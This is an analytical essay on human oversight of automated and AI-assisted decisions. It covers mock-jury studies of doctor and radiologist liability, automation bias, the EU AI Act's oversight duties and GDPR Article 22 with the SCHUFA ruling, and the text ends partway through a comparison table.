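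They also conclude that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but the tenth video suggests that the appearance of a choice was enough. Nothing could save the drone in that video, so people with six buttons had no more control over the crash than people with one. They still felt more responsible, perhaps because some of the options looked plausible and their choices had mattered in the earlier videos.

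A bank could produce the same feeling by adding a "refer to supervisor" button when the supervisor confirms every refusal. Both buttons would lead to a refusal, so the clerk would still be doing what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring, but she might feel that she had turned the courier down.

The participants were novices and nothing real was at stake. The questionnaire did not cover the company that deployed the drone. No outsiders saw the crash, so the study does not show whether observers would have excused the people with one button.

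### Whom observers blame

Experiments suggest that observers judge machines and humans by different standards. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used stories in which one party tells another to make money and the second decides to hack bank accounts. When the researchers swapped the roles of the human and the AI system, participants blamed the system less than the human for the same decision.

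Many people nevertheless put some of the blame on the machine. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines where that share goes when the machine cannot bear it. In the study, 199 Americans each acted as a juror in two stories about accidental harm involving generative AI. They divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks in both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the system some of the fault in at least one story.

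Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked for a new division. If people thought of the system as the company's product or employee, its share should have gone to the company. In 71 of 97 answers, at least part of that share went to the user or the victim.

This figure exaggerates the shift, because scaling up the remaining shares to total 100 gives everyone a little more. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found that extra blame moved to the user or victim in 26 of 95 answers. One participant, judging a leaked manuscript, first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. With the AI removed from the list, the same participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. The company's share fell even though the AI was its own system. Elish's moral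 crumple zone is usually an operator, but here some of the blame moved to the person who had been harmed.

### Doctors who accept or reject treatment advice

A doctor is negligent if the care falls below what a reasonably careful doctor would provide, and courts have traditionally judged this by customary practice. Legal scholars therefore worried that doctors would avoid unusual AI advice, since following it would expose them to lawsuits. This worry led to studies of mock jurors in medicine.

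*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction in March 2020 on a representative sample of American adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose, 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose, and the patient came to harm in every version. The 1,356 people who passed the checks rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

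Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. They added 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts commonly leave the question to a lay jury. Higher ratings mean that participants found the decision more reasonable.

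| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In all four groups, participants rated a doctor who rejected standard advice as significantly less reasonable than one who accepted it. Rejecting nonstandard advice gave the doctor no such advantage. In 2020 it received slightly lower ratings than accepting the advice, and in the later samples the ratings for the two decisions were statistically equivalent. However, the equivalence test was lenient because it allowed differences of up to half a standard deviation.

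Tobia and colleagues call this pattern "follow both" because people give credit for standard care and also for agreeing with the AI. In a rough comparison of the 2020 averages, a given dose scored 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when the AI had advised against it, and the standard dose scored 0.68 points higher than the nonstandard one. For the American adults in 2023, the differences were 0.42 and 0.29. The pattern held, but the credit for agreeing with the AI shrank to about a third of its earlier size. The drop may partly reflect who was excluded, as well as changing attitudes, since the later study excluded nearly half of its American participants for incomplete answers or failed checks, compared with about a third in 2020.

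The German physicians were more lenient overall, and they rated accepting nonstandard advice as highly as accepting standard advice. Tacconelli and colleagues still classify their answers as "follow both", but a preference for agreeing with the AI would fit the answers about as well, and roughly 60 physicians per version are too few to distinguish the two explanations. The physicians all came from four university hospitals, so they may differ from the experts whom courts appoint.

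### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

In radiology, the AI's correct answer can become evidence against the doctor. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this in an experiment summarised in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Mock jurors read about a radiologist sued by a patient or family for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682), then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* lists the percentages who sided against the radiologist.

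| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| AI also missed it | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| AI found it | 72.9 | 78.7 |
| AI also missed it, and 1 per cent of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0 | 56.4 |
| AI found it, and 50 per cent of its "abnormal" results are wrong | 48.8 | 73.1 |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with the version without AI, the share who sided with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed, but not significantly different when the AI had missed it too. Knowing the error rates helped the radiologist, strongly in the bleed case and less in the cancer case.

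Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as magic, so a reminder that it makes mistakes makes them more forgiving. This fits the 50 per cent figure, from which jurors learn that half of the AI's alarms are false and that a careful radiologist has to dismiss many of them. It fits the 1 per cent figure less well, because that describes a very reliable system. Jurors may instead have inferred that any bleed such a system missed must have been hard to see.

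Verdicts also depended on whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, gave 282 people the case of the brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, and found no bleed either time. In the single-read version, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) in the double-read version. The double-read figure is close to the 56.3 per cent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading twice seems to have removed most or all of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI.

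The two versions differed in the number of readings and in whether the radiologist had formed an independent opinion, so jurors may have rewarded the extra effort, the independence or both. The distinction matters to a hospital because a second look after the AI's flag would add effort without an independent first opinion. Bernstein told the American Journal of Managed Care (*AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability*, 2026) that double reading takes longer and that each practice has to weigh the time against the legal risk.

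### From a written case to a verdict

Real trials could produce different results from these experiments. Each side would normally call an expert, and one of them would explain why a good doctor might disagree with the AI. Jurors would also discuss the case before deciding, whereas the participants answered alone after reading a short text. A 17-point change in individual opinions could become a larger or smaller change in verdicts.

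All of the medical stories also begin after the harm. A doctor choosing a dose has to consider both how likely each option is to hurt the patient and how a jury would later see it. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident the AI is wrong may lower the total legal risk by rejecting its advice, because an unharmed patient has no malpractice claim.

The cancer-drug experiments used a single story, and the double-reading result comes from another. The radiology stories also leave out the opposite mistake, in which a radiologist follows a false alarm and the patient is harmed by an unnecessary procedure. Without that comparison, the experiments cannot show that agreeing with the AI is safer overall, and support only the narrower conclusion that missing an abnormality looks worse when the AI found it.

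### Defensive agreement with AI

Professionals who expect this reaction may go along with the machine to protect themselves (defensive agreement). They can feel this pressure even when few cases go to trial. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, but Tacconelli and colleagues note that expectations about liability can reach doctors through hospital policies and insurers. Fear of lawsuits is already widespread in radiology. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review, cites a survey in which over 52 per cent of breast imaging specialists named it as a source of stress.

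Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether keeping the AI's results on file changes radiologists' decisions. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The AI results were fake, and 12 were deliberately wrong (eight false alarms and four missed cancers). In one session the radiologists believed the AI's results would stay on file, and in another they believed the results would be deleted.

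When the radiologists believed their results would be kept on file, they ordered unnecessary scans for 86.0 per cent of the AI's false alarms, compared with 80.5 per cent when they expected the results to be deleted. They also missed more of the four cancers that the AI had missed, 33.0 against 26.7 per cent, but this difference was not significant. The analysis covered only five radiologists, who each judged eight false alarms per session, so the significant difference amounts to about two decisions out of 40. The AI's wrong advice had a much larger effect. Without AI, the same radiologists had ordered scans for 51.4 per cent of the eight false-alarm patients and missed 2.7 per cent of the four cancers. Defensive agreement therefore seems to be real but small compared with ordinary automation bias, at least in an experiment where nobody could be sued.

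Evidence from hospitals suggests the pressure can fade with experience. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff in Scotland before and after their hospitals introduced software that flags possible lung cancer on chest X-rays. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with it at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. In a randomised trial of AI for prioritising chest X-rays, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), staff also reported that they quickly dismissed most false alarms. Both findings rely on self-reports, and the Scottish interviews included only eight radiologists, seven of whom took part again afterwards.

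Even radiologists who feel free to disagree with the AI may lose time doing so. One in Scotland asked colleagues for a second opinion on X-rays that would have passed as normal without the AI's flag. Another estimated reading 1,400 X-rays a week instead of 1,500 because they had to check each flag.

Defensive agreement can harm patients. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird describes the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up tests, and the expense for everyone who pays for healthcare. If half of an AI system's alarms are false, as in the mock-jury case, a radiologist who follows every alarm sends as many healthy patients as sick ones for more tests. Agreement helps patients when the AI is right and the radiologist would have been wrong, but it harms them when the radiologist knows better and defers anyway. Catching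 the AI's mistakes is the main reason for having a radiologist check the result.

The available remedies have drawbacks. Double reading made the radiologist look better, but the patient in the story suffered the same brain damage, and the experiment did not measure whether the routine finds more bleeds. Deleting the AI's results might reduce defensive agreement slightly, but it would destroy evidence that an injured patient may need. Telling jurors the error rates avoids both problems, provided that someone has measured them for the right group of patients. For example, if a system detects 90 per cent of bleeds and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy scans, half of its alarms will be false when one patient in ten has a bleed. When only one in a hundred does, about 92 per cent will be false.

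## What the EU AI Act requires of interfaces and overseers

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these design questions into legal duties. Its human oversight rules cover *high-risk* AI systems. These include stand-alone systems used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, education or public services. The courier's credit score falls into this group. Systems built into regulated products are also high-risk if they affect safety and the product needs an independent assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Article 14 governs how the provider must design a high-risk system for oversight, and Article 26 governs how the deployer must use it.

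### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, neither article applies. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the rules now start on 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

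A system already on the market at the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. If the software firm lawfully sells its scoring model to one bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged model to others without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

The July regulation also stopped these articles from applying directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit the oversight requirements where sector law already protects people equally well.

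A weaker duty, covering staff "AI literacy", has applied to providers and deployers since February 2025. The July regulation reduced it to taking measures that support AI literacy, with no guaranteed level for any individual. A bank must therefore do something to teach its clerks about AI, but the Act does not yet require anyone to give them an override button.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The law therefore regulates the interface as well as the model. It does not define which tools are appropriate, leaving that to guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, which covers human-machine interfaces.

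Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Automation bias has been studied for decades, so a provider would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a clerk confirming every refusal. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. For instance, it might add a button for requesting a second opinion and state in the instructions how long a proper review takes.

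The article then lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand its capacities and limits and to notice when it malfunctions or performs unexpectedly. If the provider knows that the score is unreliable for self-employed people, the clerk must be able to find this out. A warning on the courier's file would help the clerk more than a sentence deep in a manual, but the Act does not specify which to use.

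Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system advises on human decisions. A clerk who sees only the word "decline" has little to interpret, because she can't see the score, the cut-off or the distance between them. Adding an explanation might satisfy the clause on interpretation without helping her catch errors, because explanations can make people more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong.

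In any particular situation, the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A screen whose only button is "confirm" would fail this requirement. It is less clear whether a screen that requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature for every override would pass, since the overseer can override the output but has strong reasons not to.

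Overseers must also be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The meaning of a safe state is fairly clear for a robot arm, but stopping a lending or welfare system may leave people without a decision or without money.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes ways to intervene in a system that go beyond watching it but stop short of shutting it down. A driver whose car is parking itself might pause it while children pass, steer by hand for a moment, or make it turn further from a tree just this once. Similarly, the clerk might put the courier's refusal on hold until new accounts arrive, change the decision, or correct the data and thresholds for this file. She might also test how a different income figure would affect the result. After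 each intervention, the system returns to normal operation. Herrmann thinks the organisation should reconfigure or replace a system that needs constant intervention.

Deployers of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each catches 40 per cent of false matches independently, together they catch 64 per cent. The gain is smaller if both rely on the same displayed match score, because they will tend to miss the same errors. Two checkers also reject more correct matches, about 10 per cent if each wrongly rejects 5 per cent. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to detention.

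### The deployer's duties under Article 26

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. The Act treats banks as meeting the monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law.

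Article 26 sets no limit on an overseer's workload, and it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A clerk with forty files and no time to read them arguably lacks the "necessary support" the article requires, but the text is unclear on this. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying the article, and these could clarify it.

Some deployers do not realise that they have these duties. A practitioner who helps firms prepare for the Act reports that many of them see Article 26 as the vendor's job (*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals).

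### Awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but does not expressly require anyone to reduce it. They warn that providers may treat this as a duty to notify overseers, which a line on the login screen would satisfy.

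Such a notice may have little effect. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who were warned that their model was biased followed it as readily as others followed a fair model. This evidence is indirect, because the warning was about the model's bias rather than the professionals' own. Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 more strictly. They argue that because it demands *effective* oversight, providers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely.

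The duty also falls expressly only on providers, although psychological research traces the bias to many conditions that the deployer controls.

| Possible cause of automation bias | Who mainly controls it | Relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| How the screen presents advice | Provider | Article 14: appropriate interface tools |
| What overseers know about the system's limits | Provider | Article 14: understanding and awareness |
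| Training and choice of overseers | Deployer | Article 26: competence and training |
| Workload and time pressure | Deployer | None explicit, perhaps "necessary support" |
| Pressure from managers and colleagues | Deployer | None explicit, perhaps "authority" |

Laux and Ruschemeier propose closing this gap by reading the two articles together, so that deployers must also enable awareness as far as they control the causes. They call this reading plausible, but no court has yet had the chance to confirm it.

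The Act does not mention the opposite error, algorithm aversion. A provider who wants to be safe under Article 14 might therefore design a screen that encourages people to reject good advice. In the formula for review, this raises *d*, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, but also *f*, the share of right outputs that she overrides. The deployer and the people affected by the decisions bear the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep decisions under human control.

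A provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list from the duty by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The provider makes this judgement before launch, and no authority reviews it in advance. People may still defer to such a system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, so the provider of the courier's score could not use it.

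### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, doubts that requiring human oversight works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do the oversight they prescribe. Green also argued that the policies make flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a bad system on the grounds that a person will check it, and afterwards both the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

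Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, draws on this proposal in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). It recommends rejecting some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, because no overseer can fix a method that is unsound or violates fundamental rights.

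A defender of the Act could reply that oversight under Article 14 is not meant to replace a sound system. Providers must also meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and data, and oversight deals mainly with the risks that remain. Unless authorities enforce those other requirements, this reply does not answer the charge that oversight legitimises bad systems.

Green's claim about human ability is also too general. His doubts are most justified when the machine is better at the task than the overseer, since the pooled experiments suggest that people add more when they outperform the machine.

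In a 2023 article on "institutionalised distrust", Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or biased and proposes safeguards against this. The European Data Protection Supervisor sets out Laux's principles, which include written justifications, limited terms for overseers, collective decisions, a right to go to court and published tests of how well the oversight works. Laux and Green agree on justification and testing, but Laux focuses more on making overseers trustworthy.

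Green's remedy is meant for governments, and the public has no comparable vote on a private bank's scoring model. Approval before use also cannot guarantee that oversight will still work if a bank later doubles its clerks' caseload.

### Conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sarah Sterz and colleagues, 2024) identifies four conditions for effective human oversight: overseers need the means to change the outcome, the information to judge it, enough agency to act on their judgement, and intentions that fit the role. The European Data Protection Supervisor adopts these conditions and describes systems that did not meet them.

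An override button would not have fixed the problems with human oversight in Poland's system for profiling jobseekers or Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Robodebt compared tax and welfare records to find overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

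Among other measures, the Supervisor recommends enough time for review, protection for staff who override the system, and training that includes examples of its failures. Research on process control found that experiencing such failures in training can reduce automation bias. A bank could have new clerks work through old files where the score was wrong.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Their framework breaks the overseer's task into steps that can fail separately. To monitor a system, she must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The clerk lacks information if nobody tells her that the score is unreliable for self-employed people. She may not notice a warning in grey type at the foot of the screen, or she may think "low confidence" describes the courier's finances.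 To intervene, she also needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is practical in the time available.

The framework divides oversight among several layers. The clerk handles single cases in real time, analysts look for patterns and can have the model retrained, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. If the score leads to too many refusals of self-employed people, an analyst with a year of decisions can detect it, while a clerk who sees one courier at a time cannot. For this kind of error, a report to the analyst would help more than a better screen for the clerk.

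Gaube and colleagues used their template to document oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that each of two designated overseers might leave the responsibility to the other. The same could happen under the two-person rule for biometric identification. The template helped find gaps in oversight plans, but the researchers did not measure whether it prevents harm.

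### How an inspector could test compliance

Awareness is a state of mind, so an inspector who visits the bank in 2028 cannot observe it directly. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision rarely proves automation bias. A clerk who confirmed a wrong refusal may have read the whole file and agreed with the refusal.

The easiest test is a checklist. An inspector can confirm that the screen has an override button, that the instructions describe the system's limits and that the clerks have had training. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards could include a list of known causes of automation bias and their remedies, verified by psychologists and updated as research develops. A checklist can reveal that a safeguard is missing, but not whether an existing one works. The Polish offices, for example, could have passed the check for an override.

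Planted errors test the overseer's performance directly. Security screeners are already tested this way through Threat Image Projection, software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and then tells the screener whether they caught the threat. At the bank, the inspector could measure *d* by adding invented applications with a wrong "decline" and counting how many the clerks correct.

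The test needs a fair number of files. If clerks correct 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated correction rate is 40 per cent, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. To measure *f*, the inspector also needs a much larger set of files on which the system is right. If clerks override 10 of 500 correct outputs, the estimate is 2 per cent, but the margin of about 1.2 points either way is too wide to show whether they meet the 2.1 per cent limit from the earlier example. The inspector would have to pool results from many clerks and files.

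Planted errors also need an agreed right answer. A mistyped income works well because anyone who checks the accounts can find it. Fairness is harder to test. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. The employer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios. An inspector therefore could not simply plant this shortlist and mark the overseer wrong for accepting it.

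Override rates are easy to collect from ordinary records. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about independent judgement. The figure alone cannot show whether officers are exercising independent judgement, because they should often agree with a system that is usually right.

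An override rate reveals little about how well a clerk catches errors, as the earlier formula shows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loan files have wrong outputs. A careful clerk who corrects 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the correct outputs makes 39 overrides and leaves 49 wrong decisions. A clerk who overrides 39 files at random has the same override rate, 3.9 per cent, but leaves about 85 wrong decisions. Override rates are more useful as an alarm, for example when a clerk never overrides anything or when the rate stays the same after a faulty update. Time stamps can add to the evidence, since a clerk who decides in three seconds cannot have read the loan file.

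Laux and Ruschemeier think experimental testing could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find it too expensive to require for every high-risk system. In individual disputes, they expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight.

A provider can test its screen on recruited users before selling it, but it cannot reproduce the bank's caseload or managers. A test at the bank includes both, though a poor result could be due to either the screen or the workload. To find out which, the inspector could have the bank give a random half of its clerks fewer files for a month. If those clerks caught many more of the planted errors than the others, the bank would have to answer for the workload under Article 26. If they did no better, the inspector would have reason to look at the provider's screen.

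## When the law treats a decision as made by a machine alone

EU data protection law already gives the courier some protection, although the AI Act's oversight rules will not apply to the clerk's screen before December 2027. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, known as solely automated decisions. Whether the refusal of her loan is one of them depends on what the clerk contributed.

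### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies under three conditions. There must be a decision about the person. It must be "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling, the use of personal data to predict things such as whether someone will repay a loan. It must also have legal effects for the person or affect them to a similar degree. A refused loan can easily meet the last condition, and the GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

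There are three exceptions. The bank may let the machine decide if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the courier, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she explicitly consents. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

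If the clerk takes a real part in the refusal, the decision is not *solely* automated and Article 22 does not apply. The bank then needs no exception and does not have to give the courier these safeguards, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. This gives the bank a reason to involve a person in such decisions, whether or not that person improves them.

Under February 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, and they set no minimum time for a review.

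Even substantial human intervention at earlier stages appears irrelevant, according to the legal scholar Sarra, whom Chiodo and colleagues quote. The bank's managers might spend months debating the cut-off, but if nobody considers the courier's own file, the refusal is still solely automated.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scores in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. To predict behaviour such as repayment, SCHUFA calculates a score by comparing a person with others who have similar characteristics. The woman asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that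 it only informed its clients, who made the decisions themselves.

The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision under Article 22.

The EU Court of Justice held that generating a credit score automatically is itself a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court, which referred the case, had reported that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. The Court also read Article 22 as prohibiting such decisions in principle, even if the person affected never invokes it.

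The Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision mainly to close a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to information about the logic behind solely automated decisions. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could decline to explain the score because it had decided nothing, while the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. Treating the score as the decision places the duty to explain on the organisation that has the information. A 2025 judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, addresses what the explanation must contain.

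The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. An agency can still rely on one of the exceptions, and the Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid authorisation.

The Court did not define "strongly". As with VioGén, a high rate of agreement with the score would not show whether clerks deferred to it or judged the files themselves. The judgment also concerned a score that one organisation sends to another, whereas the courier's bank runs the purchased model itself, so the ruling does not directly cover her case. The Court's reasoning about the weight of a score may still extend to it, and the bank cannot blame an outside agency for withholding the explanation.

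### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a Digital Omnibus on data rules. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed parts of the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft from February, reproduces the Commission's wording. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that such decisions are allowed "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies.

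EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also calls it a departure from a general ban. Taken literally, "forbidden unless" and "allowed only where" permit the same decisions if the exceptions are the same. The wording still matters because a person can more easily enforce a right than a condition on someone else's permission, and because the Court of Justice based its SCHUFA reasoning on the existing text.

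The Commission's proposal would also widen the contract exception, which would probably matter more to the courier. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, she can argue that the bank does not need a machine to decide alone, because a clerk could read her file. That argument would fail under the proposal. The accompanying recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) would require the bank to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but not to compare them with a human decision.

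The Council, which represents the member states' governments, at first dropped the change. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the weakening of Article 22 was "no longer present" in the first compromise. A new version appeared on 21 May in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), another draft. It restored the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and listed the three exceptions and the safeguards. Its recital still appears to accept the Commission's main point, that a bank may automate a decision even though a human could make it. On that reading, the Council would keep the form of the prohibition but make the contract exception easier to use.

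The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once it has done so, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. White's account covers the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention automated decisions, so the May draft only indicates where the Council was heading on Article 22. As of December 2026, the original Article 22 still applies.

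### The British and Californian tests

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. These provisions came into force on 5 February 2026. Ministers can make regulations specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

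The British test resembles the EU guidelines, but failing it has milder consequences. For most data, the Act drops the general prohibition and requires safeguards instead. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British bank could therefore remove the clerk and still comply, provided the courier can reach a person afterwards. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

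California's privacy regulator adopted its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

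If the reviewer falls short on any of these points, the business must notify people before using the technology for significant decisions, including decisions on loans. It must also explain the decision on request and let people opt out, with some exceptions, including for businesses that let people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet these duties. The duties don't apply to many consumer loans, because the underlying privacy law exempts data already covered by federal financial privacy law.

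An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, and gave a score as one example. That would have been close to the SCHUFA test. The final version dropped this provision, so the rules don't cover a decision made by a competent reviewer with real authority, even if she gives the score great weight. In the EU, the score might still count as an automated decision by the agency that produced it, despite the same reviewer's involvement.

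### One score, three clerks

Suppose the bank buys the courier's score from an outside agency, so the SCHUFA judgment applies directly. The bank could present the score to a clerk in three ways. The first clerk sees only the word "decline" and a "confirm" button. The second sees the score and the whole file, and can approve or refuse the loan, but has 30 seconds. The third reads the file and records a decision, then sees the score and may change her mind. The table applies the wording of each test to these three cases, and its last row gives the class each case would fall into under Chiodo and colleagues' definitions.

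| Test | Can only confirm | Has the file and 30 seconds | Decides first, then sees the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read with the 2018 guidelines | Solely automated | Doubtful | Human involvement likely |
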